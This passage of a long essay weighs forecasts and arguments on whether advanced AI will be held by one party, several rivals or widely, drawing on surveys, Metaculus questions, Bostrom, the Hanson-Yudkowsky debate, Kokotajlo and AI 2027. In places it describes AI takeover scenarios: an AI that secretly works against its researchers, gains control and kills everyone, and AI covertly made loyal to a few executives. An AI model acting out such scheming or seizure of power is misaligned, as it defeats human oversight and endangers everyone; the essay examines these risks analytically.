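With mitigation, the experts' estimate fell by 7 points for power centralisation and by 10 for competitive dynamics. The paper warns that a risk can fall further simply because it started higher, but that doesn't explain this difference, since power centralisation started higher and fell less. The experts seem to think that ordinary policy would do more about reckless racing than about concentrated power.

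"Concentration" is just as ambiguous in an older survey. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered American voters to rate 18 risks on a slider from 0 to 100 percent (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). One item asked how likely advanced AI was, in the next decade or two, to lead to monopolies or to concentrate power "in a small number of companies". Respondents who expected one giant AI company and those who expected four should both have given high answers.

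Voters rated the risks as more likely overall than the researchers did. Both groups considered economic risks, which include this item, much more likely than existential ones such as the collapse of civilisation. Many respondents may therefore have doubted that everyone would have powerful AI, but their answers don't show whether they expected a centralised or a multipolar pattern instead. The researchers were also a small sample of the 8,000 people Gruetzemacher and colleagues had emailed.

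A third survey, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked more directly how diffused or concentrated frontier AI capabilities would be by 2035, and which events would change respondents' estimates. More than 60 percent said capabilities would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading laboratory, or if a serious accident threatened national security or public safety. More than 65 percent said capabilities would spread if someone released a major open-source frontier model, or if countries in the Global South formed a coalition around compute.

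Those percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that the events will happen. They do suggest how a forecaster should react if one does. A nationalisation, for example, should raise the probability of the centralised pattern.

### Crowd forecasts

Metaculus is a crowd-forecasting website that lets anyone submit a probability and then combines the answers. Its question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gives a multipolar world as the alternative. In late 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 33 percent. About a year earlier, 54 forecasters had put it at 50 percent, with a range from 17 to 74 percent. The estimate fell 17 points while the number of forecasters rose by only five, so it is not very stable, and the range suggests that the forecasters disagreed strongly.

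A singleton also differs from a single holder. One company might have the only human-level AI but be unable to dominate everyone else, in which case AI would be centralised without there being a singleton. An AI that escaped human control and took over would be a singleton in the usual sense, but no person or organisation would hold it. The question has only two outcomes, so the other 67 percent covers both a few rivals and wide public access.

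Forecasters give much lower odds to dominance by a company. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), which concerns the world economy, 32 forecasters put the chance at 7 percent in October 2024, and 58 put it at 3 percent in mid-2025. The average of the individual answers in October 2024 was 14.1 percent, so a few people must have thought it far more likely than the rest did. On a related question by will_aldred (2024), about whether an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI, the forecast was 6 percent in late 2025.

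These low numbers are compatible with a one-in-three chance of a singleton, because the singleton could be a government or an AI. The questions about companies also come from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* series (2024), which assumes AGI has not caused human extinction, so they leave out some of the worst futures.

Forecasters have also estimated who will develop AGI first. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87 percent chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation. In Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, forecasters gave a 12 percent chance in December 2024 that the group would belong to a nationalised organisation. Together, these forecasts suggest that a government monopoly is unlikely when AGI first appears. They don't cover how long the first company would remain the only one with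 AGI, or whether a government would later take over the company.

On the contest between the United States and China, Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) had an estimate of 25 percent, with a range from 15 to 50 percent, based on answers from only 17 people. The question resolves as "yes" in ambiguous cases, which should push the estimate up. The largest model also may not be the best one.

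FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) asks a far more precise question, whether an open-weight model will rank first on a major leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. In mid-2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The gap looked smaller on LMArena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The leader was rated 1507 and the best explicitly open model 1471, which means voters would prefer the leader only about 55 percent of the time.

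Anyone could check the result of this question, but it requires more than the decentralised pattern does. An open model that was always a month behind the best closed one would never rank first, yet it would give almost anyone with enough hardware nearly the best AI in the world.

Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress deserve some suspicion, because experts have recently underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Experts who misjudged progress on a programming test by five years could also misjudge which companies will still be competing when AGI arrives.

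### Why some studies give no odds

Pavel and colleagues at RAND had good reason to choose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, because a government may need a plan for a disastrous future that has only a 5 percent chance of happening.

The Centre for Future Generations left likelihoods out of *Advanced AI Possible Futures* for a different reason. It wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously and discuss the decisions that might lead to it or prevent it. Officials who saw that a scenario had a 10 percent chance might stop reading. The probabilities also depend partly on what officials do, so a published number could become wrong because people acted on it.

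However, the centre implicitly gave some combinations a very low probability by discarding them as implausible. One was an arms race between the United States and China without AI that can automate AI research. The centre argued that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without such AI.

The Centre for Future Generations also changed its view of what was plausible while it was working on the scenarios. After DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, it revised one ending of its Takeoff scenario to include more developers in more countries. It published no odds, so readers cannot tell how far the releases changed its view.

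Forecasters can also avoid the problem by asking only what would follow if something happened. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, considers how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will emerge.

Forecasters can also combine scenarios with probabilities. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes a pilot project in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tension between the United States and China, and used crowd forecasting to anticipate changes over the following five years. The same approach would suit the spread of AI. A crowd can more easily forecast whether an open-weight model will top a leaderboard next year than whether the world will be decentralised in 2040, and the first answer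 is some evidence about the second.

### A forecast that adds up

A coherent forecast needs outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) has this form, although it is not about who holds AI. Its 220 forecasters divided 100 percent among five futures, from 12 percent for "AI-Fizzle" to 27.1 percent for "Futurama".

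Four outcomes would be enough for a forecast of who will hold advanced AI: centralised, multipolar, decentralised and none of these. The last would include AI that nobody controls and catastrophes that leave nobody to control it. Omitting it can distort the estimates for the other three. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the leading government tries to gain sole control of AI and a 40 percent chance that it agrees to share. If 30 percent of the attempts at sole control avoid catastrophe, and 70 percent of the agreements do, the chance of catastrophe is 54 percent. One holder is then less likely than several, at 18 percent against 28, even though the government is more likely to attempt sole control.

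The forecast also needs a capability level or a date. If it uses a date, it must include a fifth outcome, in which AI of the relevant kind does not exist yet.

Finally, the forecaster should give separate probabilities for different takeoff speeds, because a lead of a few months matters much more if takeoff is fast. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the time from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. Such ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecast, leaving a 25% chance of a faster takeoff and a 25% chance of a slower one. The table uses these weights, but its other percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.

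| Outcome | Under 8 months (25% likely) | 8 months to 10 years (50%) | Over 10 years (25%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 50% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Multipolar | 30% | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| Decentralised | 5% | 20% | 40% | 21% |
| None of these | 15% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Each overall figure is the average of the three percentages in its row, weighted by the chance of each takeoff speed. For centralised AI this is 0.25 × 50 + 0.50 × 20 + 0.25 × 10, or 25 percent. Suppose a second forecaster accepts the percentages for each speed but gives the fastest takeoff a 70 percent chance, the middle one 20 percent and the slowest 10 percent. Centralised AI then rises to 40 percent and multipolar AI falls to 35 percent. The two forecasters would name different patterns as the most likely only because they disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

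## The case for expecting one holder

A single holder is most likely if takeoff is fast, because rivals then have little time to catch up. People who expect one usually argue that AI will become good enough to speed up AI research. The developer with the best AI would gain most, because it could use a new model in its own research months before anyone else had an equal. Its lead would grow faster than rivals could copy its work, until it was far enough ahead to stop them from ever catching up.

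AI would already be centralised before that last step, which matters mainly for how long the pattern lasts.

### Takeoff against lag

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes a one-week takeoff before the runner-up starts, but the two go through almost all of a 30-year takeoff together. A takeoff of about a year could produce either outcome.

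Past technology races give some idea of how far rival AI projects might lag behind the leader. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States put a satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik. If the gaps between AI projects are similar, a takeoff lasting days would nearly always leave one project with no close rival, while a takeoff lasting several decades would almost never do so.

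The speed of takeoff is harder to estimate. Bostrom treats it as the effort put into improving the AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom therefore thinks the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff. A project past the crossover will widen its lead over rivals that still depend on human researchers.

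Bostrom defines that advantage as one "sufficient to enable complete world domination", a definition Takahashi quotes and then tightens. It describes an ability, which its holder might choose not to use.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about much the same thing six years before Bostrom's book, mainly in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They debated it again live in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects their exchange, describes the central question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom".

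*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and the resulting AI could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. "Local" matters for who holds AI because it means that one system becomes far more capable than everything else. An AI that redesigns itself also improves the designer, so it can repeat the process many times without outside help.

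Hanson thought AI would arrive more the way farming and industry did. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises this view, many people invent and improve different technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others something to build on. Inventions also spread through sales, imitation and people changing jobs. An inventor may get rich from a head start, but nobody makes more than a small share of the improvements, and everyone needs the rest.

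The two therefore disagreed mainly about how much of the important progress would happen inside one project. A project could get far ahead of the others if most progress came from a few insights and it found them, but a project that cut itself off would fall behind if progress took thousands of small improvements from many places.

AI development since 2008 has looked more like Hanson's account than Yudkowsky's. It has taken years, and several leading companies are close together. But Yudkowsky was predicting what happens once AI can do the research itself, so those years only partly test his prediction.

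### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead can become enormous even if takeoff lasts a year or more. Suppose that effective capability grows sixfold a year, measured, for example, by how much compute a fixed set of methods would need to produce an equally good model. A leader who is four months ahead then has about 1.8 times the follower's effective capability (the cube root of six, since four months is a third of a year).

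Now suppose AI makes progress ten times faster, which packs ten years of it into one, and the follower is still four months behind. The leader's advantage is then 6 to the power of 10/3, or about 390. The general formula is:

ratio = (yearly growth) ^ (speed-up × lag in years)

The follower still reaches every milestone four months after the leader, but the leader now makes far more progress in four months.

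| Speed of progress | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 1.8 times |
| Ten times normal | 4 months | 390 times |
| Ten times normal | 2 months | 20 times |
| Ten times normal | 1 month | 4.5 times |
| Ten times normal | 12 days | 1.8 times |

The result depends on the follower's lag not shrinking as progress speeds up. If the lag shrinks in proportion, from four months to 12 days, the leader is no better off than before. Even shrinking to one month removes almost all of the advantage.

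A ratio of 390 also does not make the leader 390 times as powerful. By Takahashi's reasoning, if each additional move of foresight doubles the computation required, that ratio lets the leader look only eight or nine moves further ahead. That might be plenty in a cyberattack but not nearly enough to disarm a country with nuclear submarines.

### Whether the lag would shrink

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many inventors and no sudden jump. Kokotajlo still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, but later found a serious mistake in the argument.

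The argument began with military history. Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. As an example, he imagined all of 1939 Germany appearing in 1910. If history runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long.

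Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that one project could lead even if, as Hanson's side would object, it cannot out-invent the rest of the world. In the model, every project can use all the public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most innovations to use, even if the others together discover far more. If a project's speed depends on how many innovations it can use, the leader's stock of secrets also grows fastest.

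Leaks could undo this, but Kokotajlo doubted leaks would speed up along with the research, because spying and gossip depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Rivals could also unite and share their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard to organise, and pointed out that a successful alliance would be another project that might dominate.

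In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain access to 100 new ideas a year. The rivals need a year to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up tenfold and they gain 1,000 ideas a year, they need only about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

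Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This is the constant lag in the arithmetic, and it occurs when each project's speed depends only on its own discoveries. Public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars at once. The time gap closes because the rear car no longer has to wait for its own engine to speed it up. If public research supplies 90 percent of the leader's new ideas, the lag shrinks dramatically.

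The assumption is therefore about where research happens and who learns the results. Kokotajlo thought that if a company were responsible for 30 percent of the relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that share would probably still be enough for a decisive advantage. Automation could raise one company's share considerably. When a company's secret model develops methods that work only with that model, rivals cannot learn much from published papers or from hiring a few of the company's staff.

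### A company or a government

A company that tries to pull ahead by keeping its best technology to itself gives up sales, and a competitor that does sell can invest the income in research. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that AI companies often go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. That answers the objection only if such losses stay affordable. In an economy that AI was already making much richer, a company relying on last year's investment could quickly be outspent.

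A company also has to deal with the state it operates in. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose views Kokotajlo was answering, accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a smaller body such as a company would. Kokotajlo pictured a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and perhaps some trickery, rather than through war. By then, the company would probably be under the control of its own AIs.

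A national project would have fewer of these difficulties. A government can fund research from taxes without selling anything, punish leaks as crimes and defend its data centres with an army. In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the American government would not leave superintelligence to start-ups and predicted that it would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

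According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, trends in compute, spending and algorithms point to AGI by about 2027, meaning AI that can fully automate remote jobs. In this forecast, AGI then does AI research, and vastly superhuman AI follows about a year later. This superintelligence speeds up every field of science and technology, which gives its owner a decisive military advantage.

The argument is most vulnerable to theft, because another country that steals the weights can cut its lag from a year to almost nothing overnight. Aschenbrenner therefore put great emphasis on security. The argument also applies to every capable government, giving each the same reason to start a project, so it supports a single holder only if one of them has a large lead, for instance in chips, or can stop the others from continuing.

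### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a month-by-month scenario. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It concentrates on AI that can do AI research and keeps its best models to itself. By early 2026 these models make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than human researchers could manage alone. The speed-up is threefold in January 2027, tenfold in June and about fiftyfold in September, when a year's worth of progress takes a week.

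OpenBrain's American competitors are still about six months behind in July 2027, when they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Research has become ten times faster, but the lag has stayed constant, as it does in the arithmetic.

China does better because it steals the weights of an OpenBrain model in February. By August it is only two months behind, but it has half as much compute as OpenBrain, and its AI makes research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times faster. At those speeds, work that takes OpenBrain two months would take China five.

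The paper also describes a limit that could help the followers. If human researchers would run out of improvements to a given kind of AI after five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would run out after about 18 to 37 days. The leader would then have to wait for a new approach while everyone else caught up. A lead of a few months might be decisive only for a few months, so its holder would have to act quickly.

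The story in AI 2027 splits in the autumn of 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against them. In one ending, OpenBrain replaces the AI with a safer but less capable model, which narrows the company's lead over China. To protect the remaining lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, and a committee of company executives and government officials takes charge.

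America therefore gets a single project by merger, while its lead over China is shrinking. This route requires only a government with enough power over the companies and enough fear of a foreign rival, not a large research lead. A treaty wouldn't require a large lead either. American and Chinese diplomats in the story consider combining their research in one international project, which would also count as a single holder. They also consider an international inspectorate, but that would leave each country with its own AI.

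Even the ending with the merger is not clearly centralised, because China also builds a superintelligence and the two AIs negotiate a settlement that gives the weaker one a share of the resources in space. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps racing. China, three months behind, offers major concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. Their AI gradually takes control and eventually kills everyone, so this ending fits none of the three patterns.

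### What has happened since

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, compared the scenario with events and estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

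The predictions about who would have the AI have done less well. In the scenario, China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but the August update found no sign of this. The prediction of China's lag was closer. The scenario put China about six months behind, and one index of capabilities suggested four months, which the authors thought might be too low. The update also accounted for the time developers need to train models with newly discovered methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

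*AI 2027* starts with a fictional company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain has no obvious real counterpart in the autumn of 2026, when the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is close. One of the three could still break away, but it would first have to gain the lead that OpenBrain starts with.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a very different scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues for spreading AI broadly as part of such a deal. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so it does not show that they now consider a single holder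 unlikely.

### Reasons to want one, and to fear one

Some people want a single holder because it would have time to be careful. In the AI 2027 scenario, when OpenBrain's safety team asks to suspend the suspicious AI, the main argument against doing so is that China is only two months behind. A leader two years ahead could stop for six months and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two, because a lead of only a month or two would leave little room to deal with safety problems. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project with a safe and dominant AI might decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

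The main fear is that whoever controls the AI would use it to seize power. AI 2027 describes several ways this could happen. A few executives could secretly make their company's AI loyal to themselves and have it build the same loyalty into its successors, until governments and armies everywhere depended on these AIs. A president could claim command of the military's AI. Coups today need willing soldiers, but a robot army would remove that obstacle. A dictator with AI police and officials would not need human supporters either, so the regime could be very hard to overthrow.

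A seizure of power can also create a single holder where there were several. If a few people secretly controlled the AI that one company supplied to its rivals, the civil service and the army, a world that looked multipolar could become centralised in a day.

*AI 2027* suggests that developers could train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of later models. In its merger ending, every member of the committee can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in private. These measures would make it harder for one person to take over a project, but they would not reassure a foreign government that had no seat on the committee.

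The stronger the case for a single holder looks to governments, the harder they will try to stop a rival from becoming that holder. If they believe that falling a few months behind will leave them at another country's mercy, they have a strong reason to act before that happens. AI 2027 predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or one side's effective surrender. In the story, American officials ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

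## The case for expecting wide access

A developer remains the only holder of an advanced AI as long as nobody copies it, matches it or gives an equivalent away. People who expect wide access think no developer will stay in that position for long. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, and followers who have seen somebody else succeed can skip much of the trial and error. Some followers also have good reasons to release models for free that compete with the ones the leaders sell.

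### Copying and repeating

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is among the largest open-weight models of 2026. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so they would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. The figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a September 2026 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models.

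Governments have had some success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and a hostile state could match a frontier capability within months. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but a country that cannot buy enough of them to train its own model can still download one.

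Followers can also catch up without a copy. Once a leader has shown that a method works, others don't have to repeat all the experiments that failed. FuneralAI, a humorous Chinese blog about the AI industry, says the remaining work is mostly adding compute and data. Followers can also distil a leader's model if they can send it questions. American security agencies alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to train K3, though Mozilla described the claim as "asserted, and unshown".

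### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to better chips, which perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same result. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

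p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys higher performance, so the richest developers can go further than anyone has before. (*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described both effects for methods that need less training data.)

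Suppose the leading company spends $729 million on each training run, a mid-sized firm can spend $27 million and a university group $1 million. These budgets stay fixed, but the cost of matching any given model falls threefold a year. That is a little slower than the rates Pilz and colleagues report. AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, which together would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year.

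| Years after the leader's first model | Cost of matching that model | Who can afford to | What the leader's $729 million buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $729 million | The leader | $729 million of training |
| 1 | $243 million | The leader | $2.2 billion |
| 3 | $27 million | The leader and the firm | $19.7 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | All three | $531 billion |

After six years all three can build the original model, but nobody has gained on anybody. The firm is still three years behind the leader and the university group six. Each follower's wait is

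years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If costs fell sixfold a year, the waits would shrink to about 1.8 and 3.7 years. The waits would grow if the leader kept raising its budget. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the biggest spenders double their investment in training compute every two years. If the leader in the example did that, the firm would need almost five years to match the model the leader trained in year six.

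Older AI capabilities can therefore become widely available while access to the newest ones stays concentrated. In the example, the original model spreads from one company to any university group with a million dollars, but the same company has the best AI throughout.

The real gap could be wider, because followers do not get every improvement. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such advances now spread mainly through employees changing companies, leaks and independent discovery by other developers. Some advances would be of little use to a small developer anyway. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes algorithms that bring large gains in big training runs but have almost no effect, or even do harm, in small ones.

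Everyone in the example also has to train their own model. If the mid-sized firm published its weights in year three, the university group would have the model three years sooner and without paying to train it. Wide access to AI near the frontier therefore depends less on falling costs than on whether a developer with a large budget decides to publish.

### Whether the remaining gap matters

Performance on some tasks can improve only so far. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer gain much by building a better one. As more tasks reach this point, followers catch up with leaders because the leaders have little room left to improve.

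The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues more broadly that "meek" models, those trained with modest resources, should come to perform almost as well as the best, even if their developers never spend nearly as much. This is because each additional dollar of training compute improves performance by less than the one before.

Pilz and colleagues accept that this could happen, but point out that a slight advantage can matter a great deal in direct competition. A trading firm whose AI is marginally faster can take most of the profit, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the other side's. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters just needs one that is good enough, even if a company elsewhere has a better one. Convergence would probably give most people AI that is adequate for their work well before it removed the leaders' advantage in a cyberwar.

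### Why developers give models away

A company with the second-best model has trouble charging what the leader charges, but it can win users and attention by publishing the weights. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that Chinese developers need to appear to be keeping up with the frontier, because investment and adoption depend on it. He thinks economics entirely determines the supply of open models, however many people want them.

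FuneralAI, a blog that does not speak for any developer, suggests several other ways Chinese companies benefit from openness. American businesses that deploy K3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max pay the companies that made them. Openness also brings allies. When the US government considered restricting the use of open models after K3's release, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, publicly supported such models, and the blog doubts they would have done so for a closed Chinese one. Published weights can also create new customers. A hobbyist with a few graphics cards used an earlier Qwen model to develop an open-source chatbot, and devices based on it have sold over a million units.

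Price also favors wide access. According to the blog FuneralAI, Claude Fable 5 is so expensive that even large technology companies ration it. The blog predicts that open and fairly small models will eventually handle about 90 percent of AI use, leaving the hardest 10 percent to the most expensive systems. Usage already leans toward open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

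Open-weight models are popular but have not earned much money. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to run short of funds first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and expects their models to show the effects three to nine months later.

Governments could also fund open models. A state without a leading AI company has reason to want a model that no foreign supplier can withdraw, and training a model close to the frontier costs fairly little compared with running one for millions of users. Lambert therefore thinks that if the United States banned powerful open models, another country would eventually train and publish them. China has a further reason to support openness because it has fewer advanced chips. FuneralAI portrays openness as a way to turn a contest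 over compute, which China would lose, into a "protracted war" that puts every company outside the closed laboratories on the same side.

Most of these motives apply to developers who are behind. A company that took the lead could sell its best model for a high price, and a government in the lead might prefer to keep its model secret. The motives are therefore good reasons to expect developers to publish models somewhat behind the best, but much weaker reasons to expect them to publish the best. Lambert himself predicts that American closed models will pull clearly ahead, partly because their developers can learn from customers who use tools such as Claude Code for real work. He is surprised that the American developers' advantage in compute has not already produced a clear lead.

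### Many services instead of one system

Advanced AI would be harder to monopolise if it consisted of many systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which people get general intelligence from a large collection of services. A translation service, for instance, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might draw on far more knowledge than any human translator has, but it would have no plans of its own. Other services would design, test and upgrade new ones, so the collection could eventually cover every task, including AI research.

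Drexler argues that AI improves because many research groups automate more and more of their own work, which doesn't require a single machine to rewrite itself. He therefore expected the capacity for AI research to be widely distributed, and found it hard to imagine any one system being more capable than all other AI combined.

That prediction is more about systems than owners, since one company could run thousands of separate services. Drexler accepted that automated research is compatible with strong centralisation, and that a leader with fast-improving private tools could gain a wide lead. He also described how pooling data can favour centralisation. A company that combines data from all its self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, which a small rival cannot do.

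Part of Drexler's prediction now looks wrong, because he relied on a growing diversity of AI technologies and single general-purpose models have since taken over translation, programming and much else. His recommendation that developers build bounded services does not depend on that diversity. He thought such services would be safer than self-modifying agents, and a monopolist could follow this advice as easily as anyone.

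Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also combine prediction with advice. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation about how to treat it. "Normal" includes electricity and the internet, so they do not expect the effects to be small. They do expect them to take decades. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, a new capability first has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to adopt it and adapt to it. (They call this last stage diffusion, in the economists' sense.)

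If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will be adopted slowly, the case for a single holder is weaker. A company that needed ten years to turn a new capability into economic or military power could not do much with a six-month lead, and its rivals would have the same capability long before it finished. But slow adoption does not make model weights public, and by itself it is as compatible with four rival companies as with open access. Their later essay supports wide access more directly. It puts the gap between the frontier and publicly available AI at a few months at most and treats wide availability as inevitable. This is largely why they recommend that governments spend on resilience before they restrict AI.

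### Downloadable and runnable

Kimi K3's weights fit on a cheap drive, but a computer has to load them into fast memory to run the model. A high-end consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of this memory, so it would take 65 cards just to hold K3. According to Mozilla's study, the model is open, but most of those who have it can't run it.

| Model | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
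| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | At least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, or 64 or more processors in the set-up Mozilla lists |
| Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines | At least 180 gigabytes of memory | One B300 data-centre chip |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, from Alibaba | 27 billion parameters | A consumer graphics card |

Smaller models are worse. In Mozilla's data, which end on 1 September 2026, K3 was three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best open model that fits on one server was about 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip about 23. Estimates that put open models about four months behind the frontier therefore apply to models people can rent from a hosting company, not to those they can run on their own machines.

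People who cannot run K3 can still rent it. Many companies could host it, so a customer turned away by one could try another, and the original developer would have no say. This is much wider access than ChatGPT's users have. But a government could restrict it more easily than it could restrict the use of models on home computers, because it can inspect data centres and fine the companies that own them.

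The hardware problem also shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. FuneralAI gives a more recent example, rating Qwen 3.8 27B equal to Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model six months earlier. One enthusiast ran Qwen on a modified older card for a little over 3,000 yuan, or a few hundred dollars. Lambert observes that closed models have tended to be more reliable in practice than open ones with similar scores, so the comparison with Opus probably overstates Qwen's ability somewhat.

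Giving everyone the same model weights would still leave people unequal. Somebody with one graphics card can run one copy of a model slowly, while a company with a data centre can run thousands and have them work together. The more AI's usefulness depends on computation at the time of use, the less useful downloaded weights are to someone without the hardware.

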